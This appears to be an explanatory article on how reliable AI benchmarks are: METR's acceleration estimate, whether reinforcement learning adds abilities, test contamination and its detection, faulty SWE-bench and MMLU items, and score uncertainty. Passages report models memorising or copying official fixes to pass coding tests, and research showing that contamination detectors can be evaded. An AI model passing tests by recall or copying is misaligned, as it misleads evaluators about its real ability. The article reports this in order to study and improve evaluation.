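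The acceleration is also harder to see in public models. According to the newsletter thezvi, one could argue from those models alone that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no change in the rate. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The newsletter also reports that METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

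METR says its estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with easily verified answers, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The estimate could also be too low if growth has sped up again very recently, or if the index understates new models' real-world effects.

The public can't judge between these possibilities, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. The 1.9 figure has a published method and interval, but the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration depends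 much more on trusting METR's judgement.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Even if reinforcement learning caused much of the gain, it may not have taught the models anything new. This kind of training strengthens successful attempts, so a model must already succeed at least occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

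With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on every attempt. It would solve about 5% of the problems with one attempt at each, 40% with ten and 99% with 100. If training made the model always right on 60% of the problems and always wrong on the rest, it would solve 60% however often it tried. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made models more likely to find solutions they could already produce, and made them lose some others. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did add new solutions.

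One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that these studies often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 blind guesses have about a 63% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if another language model judged its reasoning to be correct as well. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems at every number of attempts tested. But guessing can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems and found correct reasoning for most of these problems. A guess will also rarely pass the tests for a computer program.

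The other main reply is that the training in these experiments was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. After this training, the model solved some puzzles that it had previously failed on every attempt. On some mathematics benchmarks where it had started out strong, its score when allowed many attempts stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Reinforcement learning may therefore extend a model's abilities in some areas but not others, with the largest gains where the model starts out weakest.

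The two sides partly disagree about what counts as already having an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts even an untrained network would eventually produce the Navier–Stokes proof. Saying that a model already has an ability is therefore meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts. As with all-or-nothing scores, the right limit depends on whether the user can run many attempts and check the answers. The experiments on both sides used small public models, and nobody outside the leading companies can repeat them on the strongest models, because the companies don't release the versions from before reinforcement learning.

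## How much do scores rise because models have seen the test?

Outsiders rarely know what a leading model trained on, so they can't rule out that it trained on the test. Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks, answers or close variants in a model's training data. It doesn't always raise the score, because the model may forget a question, or might have answered it correctly anyway. The inflation depends on how much of the test leaked and how much the exposure helped:

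inflation = share of questions leaked × (accuracy on them after exposure − accuracy on them without it)

Suppose 20% of a test's questions leaked, and a model gets 90% of those right but would have got 60% without seeing them. Its overall score is 6 points too high. A model that would have got 95% of them right without the leak can gain at most 1 point.

### How test questions reach a model

The simplest way for a model to see a test is through the benchmark's own files, which developers may collect along with the rest of the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) also lists blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions, practice questions made for fine-tuning, and deliberate training on the test to climb a leaderboard. Paraphrases and translations can repeat the content of a question in completely different words. *BAITBENCH* (2026)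 describes a route that doesn't involve the training data. A developer who repeatedly tests versions of a model on the same questions, and keeps whichever scores best, is fitting the model to those questions.

Olmo 3 is one of the few recent models with public training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its earlier training text for what they call semantic duplicates, which match a test problem in content but not in wording. They found at least one for every test problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data contained a function that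 does this by a different method.

The CodeForces figure is the less certain of the two. A language model judged whether each pair matched, and in a hand-checked sample it accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that didn't. With at least 100 candidates per problem, even a low error rate could produce a false match for many problems, though a second model rechecked the accepted pairs. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, even though the Olmo team had filtered its data. The team has since fixed this.

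A model can learn different things from such material. Memorising the answer to one question doesn't help it with any other. If it learns to recognise and solve one type of logic puzzle, it can solve new puzzles of that type but may be no better at other reasoning. Or it may learn only the test's format, such as answering with a single letter from A to D, and start to get credit for knowledge it already had.

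### Looking for traces of the test

Developers usually search their training data for runs of text that also appear in the test. OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. These searches easily miss reworded questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to the semantic duplicates they had found, no single filter caught more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together caught 11% of the duplicates for CodeForces and less than 1% for MBPP.

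Some developers now also search their training data for text similar in meaning to test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared runs of text, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Outsiders without the training data can only check whether a question is on the web. Reddy M and Karmakar did this for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8%, but a question can be online without having been in a model's training data.

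Benchmark authors can put a unique string of random characters in every file so that developers can remove any document containing it from their training data. If a model can complete the string from its first half, the files were almost certainly in its training data. But people may copy questions into forum posts without the string, so a model that can't complete it may still have been trained on the questions.

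Another group of methods looks for unusual confidence. A tester can compare the probability that a model gives to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probabilities it gives to them in 99 random orders. If the model was not trained on the benchmark, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to get the highest probability, so the risk of a false alarm is 1%. The test misses questions that appeared in the training data one at a time or in another order, and it needs access to the model's probabilities.

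Testers can also compare a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on reworded ones. A drop suggests that the model relied on the familiar wording, but rewording can also make a question unclear or change its difficulty. In Reddy M and Karmakar's test on about 100 MMLU questions, five models scored lower on average on the reworded versions. GPT-4o scored 9 points higher, but it had written those versions, so the wording may have suited it.

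A more direct check is to show the model a multiple-choice question and its right answer, hide one of the wrong options and ask for the missing text. A model that reproduces a long, oddly phrased option has probably seen the question. A match is weaker evidence when the option is easy to guess. If the other three are "both true", "both false" and "only the first is true", the fourth is obviously "only the second is true". Leading models could also recite some of the official fixes in SWE-bench Verified, which suggests they had seen those too.

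Reddy M and Karmakar also hid one word of each question. They flagged an item if the model restored that word or at least half of the hidden option, and concluded that models had memorised most of the MMLU questions they sampled. That conclusion is much too strong, because their baseline was a program that picks words at random, and language models are good at guessing missing words even in sentences they have never seen. Failing to complete an item also proves little, because a model can remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

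### Why reasoning models are harder to check

These methods work even less well on reasoning models. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half the questions in six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model, and then tested whether ten detectors could tell which questions the models had seen. Several detectors could at first. After the models went through a short period of reinforcement learning on other questions, the detectors did much worse, but most of the score inflation remained.

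The researchers traced much of this to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much a single attempt can change the model. When they removed clipping, the detector they tested kept most of its accuracy. Further ordinary training on clean examples did not hide the contamination in the same way.

They also trained finished reasoning models on half of the test questions. Scores mostly rose, but most detectors did little better than chance at telling which questions the models had seen. After training, the models were also more confident on the unseen half, which resembled the half they had trained on. Most detectors rely on a difference in confidence between seen and unseen questions, so they fail if a model has learned the problem type instead of memorising particular questions.

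The experiment, which used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, means that a clean result from these detectors is weak evidence that a reasoning model hasn't seen a test. It doesn't show that any company has hidden contamination this way. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which found no detection method that works reliably for every kind of contamination and every stage of training.

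### A fresh copy of GSM8K

Researchers can also write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and compare the scores, instead of looking for traces of exposure. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. The researchers matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, and threw out any problem on which a second person got a different answer.

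People could barely tell GSM8K and GSM1k problems apart. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, also scored about the same on both.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, including several from the Phi and Mistral families. Leading models of the time showed little or no drop. With tests of this size, a 3-point gap for one model could be chance, but in some families most versions scored lower on GSM1k. Models that gave GSM8K problems a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, as one would expect if they had memorised some of the problems. The correlation was only moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorisation probably isn't the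 whole explanation.

Even the affected models could do much of the arithmetic. Phi-2's score dropped by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large, a near-leading model, was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

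### Training on known doses of the test

A fresh copy of a test can't show how much exposure produced a given score gap. To measure that, researchers put test questions into the training data themselves. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven benchmarks into web text, repeated some of them up to 144 times, and kept another 10,000 out of the training data for comparison. The table shows the percentage of questions that models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter answered correctly.

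| Parameters | Questions never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Seeing the test four times in training added about 6 points to the smallest model's score and 16 to the largest's. The larger models also had more training data, which should have weakened the effect. When all the models trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four exposures added 5 points for the smallest and 20 for the largest.

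Training on more clean data reduces the gain from seeing test questions, because models forget them. Twelve exposures raised the 124-million-parameter model's score by 18 points when it trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, but made no detectable difference at about 300. When the researchers inserted the questions only in an early part of training, the advantage shrank as training went on, and enough clean data removed it even for questions seen 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same questions and again found that the effect grows with repetition and can fade.

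Bordt and colleagues also inserted questions partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Olmo series. Four exposures raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points, but after 13% of the remaining training, the gain had shrunk to about 2 points. Many recent models train on hundreds of tokens per parameter, so a few copies of a test early in training may have little effect on scores. Questions that appear during post-training are a greater concern, since much less clean data follows them.

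Contamination affects scores differently when the model must write out a solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. With up to 10 copies, the models solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped nearly to the maximum. Accuracy fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, but a reader who saw only the original scores might have called the jump an emergent ability.

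Long solutions are harder to recite, for the same reason that exact-match scores fall as answers get longer. Recitation also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but only roughly halved those of models with little contamination. Testers could therefore treat a steep fall as a warning sign of contamination, at least in models this small.

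Even one copy of the test in the training data lowered almost every model's loss on the test below the level that the fitted scaling law predicts for unlimited compute with clean data, although accuracy hardly changed. Contamination could therefore distort a forecast based on loss before it has much effect on scores.

### Exposure without any useful skill

In ordinary tests, a model that has seen a question might have been able to solve it anyway. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) removes this possibility with 2,048 programming tasks whose answers nobody could work out. For example, a Python program has to keep only records whose value meets a minimum, and a private list sets that minimum at random to 3, 5, 7 or 9. Each task has a unique key, and a model can know the right number only if it has seen the key and the answer together.

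Singh divided the tasks into two halves and trained two versions of each model, one on the answers to each half, repeating every record 32 times. Each task had one version that had seen its answer and one that hadn't, so differences in difficulty cancelled out. On tasks whose answers they hadn't seen, the models scored 25%, the same as guessing. Seeing the answers raised Mistral 7B's score by 3.2 points on SQL database queries and 7.2 on Python, and Gemma 4 31B's by 10.7 on SQL and 4.3 on Python.

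Rewording the task hardly changed the gain. Renaming its tables, columns or fields reduced the gain in two of the four combinations and left it about the same in the other two. After renaming, the gains ranged from 2.8 to 5.6 points. Rewording removed the whole gain in the MATH experiment, but Singh's reworded tasks kept the same key and answer, so the model could still use the key to look up the answer.

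This is strong evidence that exposure alone can raise a score. The size of the increases is a poor guide to the effect on public benchmarks, where questions rarely leak in such a regular form and models can often solve some of them anyway. It is also a poor way to compare how much each model memorises, because Singh applied the training at a different strength in each of the four combinations.

### Learning the type of problem

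Larger models can also gain on questions they haven't seen. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both halves. Training on new versions of the stories with the same underlying logic raised accuracy as much as training on exact copies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers used for training, so part of the gain may come from imitating how a stronger model solves this type of problem.

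They then tested an amount of contamination they considered realistic. They included four variants of each of 125 MuSR questions among 10,000 ordinary training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than models trained without the variants.

This dose may be too high for MuSR. The researchers estimated it from MBPP, whose simple exercises are similar to many others on the web, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched. The model also saw each variant ten times. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the uncontaminated model got worse during training.

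Training on close variants of test questions can teach a model a narrow trick, a useful skill or nothing. The gains on MuSR didn't carry over to True Detective, a benchmark of harder mystery stories, but the model scored close to guessing there and might not have improved anyway. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program. Similar training for ZebraLogic barely helped and sometimes lowered accuracy.

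### When every model practises for the test

Developers can also prepare a model for a kind of test without using any of the test's questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it cheating. It includes adding multiple-choice exercises to the training data, or choosing data because it raises benchmark scores.

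Researchers compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same training compute, models from after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared.

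The newer models' lead on MMLU seems to have come mainly from its lettered multiple-choice format. When the researchers scored each model by the probability it gave to the text of each answer, instead of asking it to choose a letter, the newer models had no significant lead. On two other benchmarks that normally use this probability scoring, the newer models led only when the researchers added lettered options. Memorised MMLU answers can't explain a lead on other tests that depends on the format.

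Giving every model equal practice also changed the rankings. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one moved by 21. Someone choosing a model to fine-tune for their own task could easily pick the wrong one from the original leaderboard.

Practice also made an apparently emergent ability show up in much smaller models. The older models' MMLU scores began to rise above guessing at about 10²² operations of training compute without practice, but at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much, after practice on 64,000 questions. A straight line relating scores to the logarithm of compute also fitted much better after practice, explaining 95% of the variation instead of 63%. Much of the original threshold therefore reflected how large a model had to be to handle lettered questions without practice. As in Wu and Lo's tests, switching to a continuous metric didn't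 remove the jump.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches more than the format of a test, so it may have given the older models a skill that the newer ones already had. The newer models' 19-point lead was real for someone who wants a model to solve such problems without further training. It was misleading only as evidence that the newer models had made better use of the same compute in general.

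### New questions, private questions and harder questions

The most common remedy is to use questions written after a model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench keeps collecting new programming problems, and LiveBench uses recent questions and is updated frequently. If each problem has a date, testers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cut-off. However, a new problem may be a close variant of an old one. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also points out that new tests are costly and can leak once released.

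Keeping the questions private avoids this for a time. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Others could check the questions once they were no longer needed. But to test a company's model, the researchers had to send the questions to the company's servers and trust it not to train on them. They held back a few extra problems in case any leaked.

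Neither remedy fully deals with models that have learned the problem type. In the MuSR experiment, accuracy rose equally on seen and unseen questions, so new questions written to the same pattern would have revealed no gap in accuracy. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also testing the model on a different benchmark from the same field, one on which it scores well above chance. If only the original score has risen, the gain is probably narrow.

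Some researchers try to correct a contaminated model's answers instead of replacing the test, for instance by making memorised answers less likely. They usually judge a correction by whether the average score returns to that of an uncontaminated model. Hou and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because errors on individual questions can cancel out in the average. For example, a correction could leave the chance of success 20 points too high on half the questions and push it 20 points too low on the other half.

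Scores may fall on new questions because the questions are harder. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro includes code that isn't public, which limits contamination, but its designers also made the tasks longer and harder, so the gap of nearly 50 points doesn't measure how much the models had memorised.

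To separate the effect of contamination from that of harder questions, a tester needs some models that couldn't have seen the old test. Suppose such a model falls from 60% on the old questions to 50% on the new ones, while a later model falls from 80% to 62%. The first drop suggests that the new questions are harder. If the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by 10 points, contamination accounts for about 8 points of the later model's 18-point drop. This estimate is rough because harder questions may not affect every model equally. Easier new questions can hide contamination by raising scores, and GSM1k may have been slightly easier than GSM8K.

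## How many benchmark tasks are faulty?

A score can also mislead because the test itself is faulty. The answer key may contain a mistake, the question may leave out information the model needs, or the automatic check may fail good answers and pass bad ones. The best-documented cases are SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software, and its successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI promoted both successors, then withdrew its support for them in 2026.

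### How a SWE-bench task is made

Open-source programmers keep their code in repositories, shared folders that also record every change. On the website GitHub, a user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, and a programmer with a solution submits a pull request containing the changes. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests (short programs that check the code's behaviour). They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

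The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, about 438,000 lines on average. It has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests. The patch counts as correct only if it passes two sets of tests. Tests in the first set failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check that the problem is gone. Tests in the second set, a median of 51 per task, passed both before and after the fix, so they check that nothing else has broken. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

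This method saves work because nobody has to write new questions or an answer key. But the programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, often after a discussion that the model can't see. In a task from the scikit-learn library, the model is given an issue report that the program ignores a setting called "copy". To pass, its patch must make the program display a warning with the exact wording that the programmers settled on only while discussing the fix.

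### From 1,699 tasks to 500

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers check a random sample of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to fail a valid solution. OpenAI dropped a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 or reported another major fault. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an unclear issue, 61.1% had unfair tests, and 68.3% had at least one serious fault. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the roughly 539 that remained.

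OpenAI made the rule strict on purpose, so 68.3% probably overestimates the share of faulty tasks. If each developer wrongly objected to 20% of sound tasks, for example, a panel of three would throw out almost half of the sound ones.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set had more easy tasks, but the success rate also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that faulty tasks had lowered scores. Tests can also fail because of the computer they run on. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says Epoch uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems.

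### Correct patches that fail

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the issue didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

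The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too strict. The issue asks that a tool for drawing diagrams of Python programs take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The programmer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests load that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails before the tests check whether its solution works.

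In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues, but the model is given only one of them. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the models were already close to that. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gave 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark. That would lower the highest possible score to about 41%, half of what the best model had already scored.

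But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter may have been added around Django 4.1, which was correct. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three recalled some of the official fixes or task descriptions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including its line numbers.

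Later models scored well above 83.6%. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. Even if Mythos 5 passed all 418 other tasks, it must also have passed about 60 of the 82. It may have memorized the fixes, or worked out the missing requirements from the surrounding code. For instance, the pylint tests also load a function called `get_visibility`, so `get_annotation` is a reasonable guess. OpenAI may also have classed some tasks as faulty that were only hard. OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks (Ganhotra, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how much each of these factors contributed.

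### Wrong patches that pass

OpenAI's February audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to miss tests that are too easy to pass. Other researchers looked for these by rechecking patches that had already passed. SWE-bench normally runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' tests and found that an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches written by an early GPT-4 system, which found that 12.75% were wrong. In about a third of the cases, the issue contained the complete solution.

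The highest estimate comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*. They had a language model write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. When they ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, 19.78% failed. The leading system fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

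Added tests can also be too strict and reject correct patches. In 53 of the 500 tasks, Yu and colleagues' new tests required details of the official fix, and they corrected these tests by hand. Some of the remaining failures are debatable. In one Django task, the official fix converts a database password to text before using it, and 25 patches failed the new test because they didn't. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't already text, so a programmer might reasonably accept those patches. The real share of wrong patches is therefore probably below 20%.

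Much smaller corrections can still change a ranking. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier effort to strengthen the tests, changed 11 of 45 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, although the leader's score fell only from 55% to 53.6%.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, some of which would take a professional days to complete. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, the designers tried to avoid the earlier problems by using private code, as well as public code under licences that make companies less likely to train on it. People also rewrote each issue as a problem statement with a list of requirements, and checked that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results.

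On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited these tasks too, in July 2026 according to Ganhotra. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

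A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, so some of those must be broken. This is possible partly because OpenAI also counted a task as broken if its tests checked too little, which makes it easier to pass than it should be. The table gives the smallest possible numbers of broken tasks passed, assuming the model passed every sound task.

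| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks passed | at least 56 | at least 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault was weak tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Passes on tasks with other faults | at least 26 | at least 36 |

By either count, weak tests can't account for all the passes on broken tasks. Memorisation could explain some of the rest. In February, OpenAI found fewer signs of it on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But Ganhotra notes that by April, OpenAI itself mentioned evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro in its launch material for GPT-5.5. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' saved history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

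The faults can't explain the whole rise. By the engineers' count, if the best models went from failing every broken task to passing every one, their scores would rise by 34 points. At least 23 of the 57 points therefore came from tasks the engineers did not judge broken, though recall or copying could have helped there too.

### How the two kinds of error combine

Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, estimated both error rates on 30 random SWE-bench Pro tasks, using a language model to judge whether each patch was right. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the benchmark's tests failed 24% of correct patches and passed 8.5% of wrong ones. If these rates applied to every model, then:

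reported score = 0.76 × share really solved + 0.085 × share not solved

A model that really solves 10% of the tasks would score about 15%, one that solves 50% would score 42%, and one that solves 90% would score 69%. The faults therefore raise the scores of models that really solve less than about 26% of the tasks and lower the scores of models that solve more. They also make progress look smaller, since an improvement from 50% to 90% appears as a gain of 27 points instead of 40.

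By this formula, a perfect model would score 76%, yet Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so the rates evidently don't hold for every model. The sample of 30 tasks was small, and a model that remembers or guesses the official fix will fail overly strict tests less often.

### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI sells coding models, so it has a stake in which benchmark people use. The Decoder suggested in February that a contaminated benchmark could make OpenAI's rivals look better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro in R&D World's June figures, almost 22 points behind Mythos 5. OpenAI rejected the benchmark in July.

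There is still good evidence that the faults are real. OpenAI's February audit also reported contamination in its own GPT-5.2. Yu and colleagues, who are mostly at universities, found that stronger tests lowered scores on 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks by an average of 16.5 points, a slightly larger drop than on SWE-bench Verified. But without OpenAI's verdicts on individual tasks, nobody else can tell whether Mythos 5's lead would shrink if only the sound tasks counted.

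Ganhotra wants every published score to come with the results of such audits and of leak checks, the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The same would apply to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, but did not describe the tasks or give results for other companies' models.

### Error rates in question-and-answer benchmarks

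Benchmarks with short answers have faults too. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. The rate varied widely by subject and was 57% in virology, where one question's official answer for preventing Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa. Other questions had two correct options, had none, or referred to a missing equation.

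Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the virology questions with a score of 57%, but when Gema and colleagues kept only the sound questions, it scored 93% and tied for first. Faulty questions can't explain every change in their rankings, though. GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, and removing faulty questions could cause that drop only if most of the questions were faulty.

In law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the official answers. A simpler explanation for law is that many of the questions don't say which country's law applies, and a model that assumes American law will often give the expected answer.

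Checking thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used the models' own results to find suspicious ones. They start from the assumption that an average score is an adequate summary of a model's ability. From this they derive a standard formula in educational testing, the Rasch model:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

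Under this formula, a better model is more likely to get any given question right, so models that pass a question should tend to have higher total scores. If the best models mostly fail a question that weaker ones pass, the question, the answer key or the grading is probably faulty. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reports that one benchmark's grading software marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong when the right answer was "$5".

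Truong and colleagues tried the method on nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions it flagged. They put the share of invalid questions in GSM8K at about 5%, although the human labels they used for testing mark 88 of 997 (8.8%) as invalid. Correcting the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. Stanford HAI's article misreports the 5% of GSM8K questions as one in 20 benchmarks.

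The 84% covers only questions that already looked suspicious, so it is not an error rate for whole benchmarks. The method can also flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest. If every model fails a question, the method can't show whether the answer key is wrong or the question is just very hard.

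## When does a benchmark stop telling models apart?

Even a benchmark without faulty questions gives only an estimate, because another equally good set of questions would produce a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a model that gets a share s of n questions right:

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 42% to 58%. If two models both score near 50%, the gap between them has a standard error of 5.5 points, because both scores are uncertain. The gap has to reach about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

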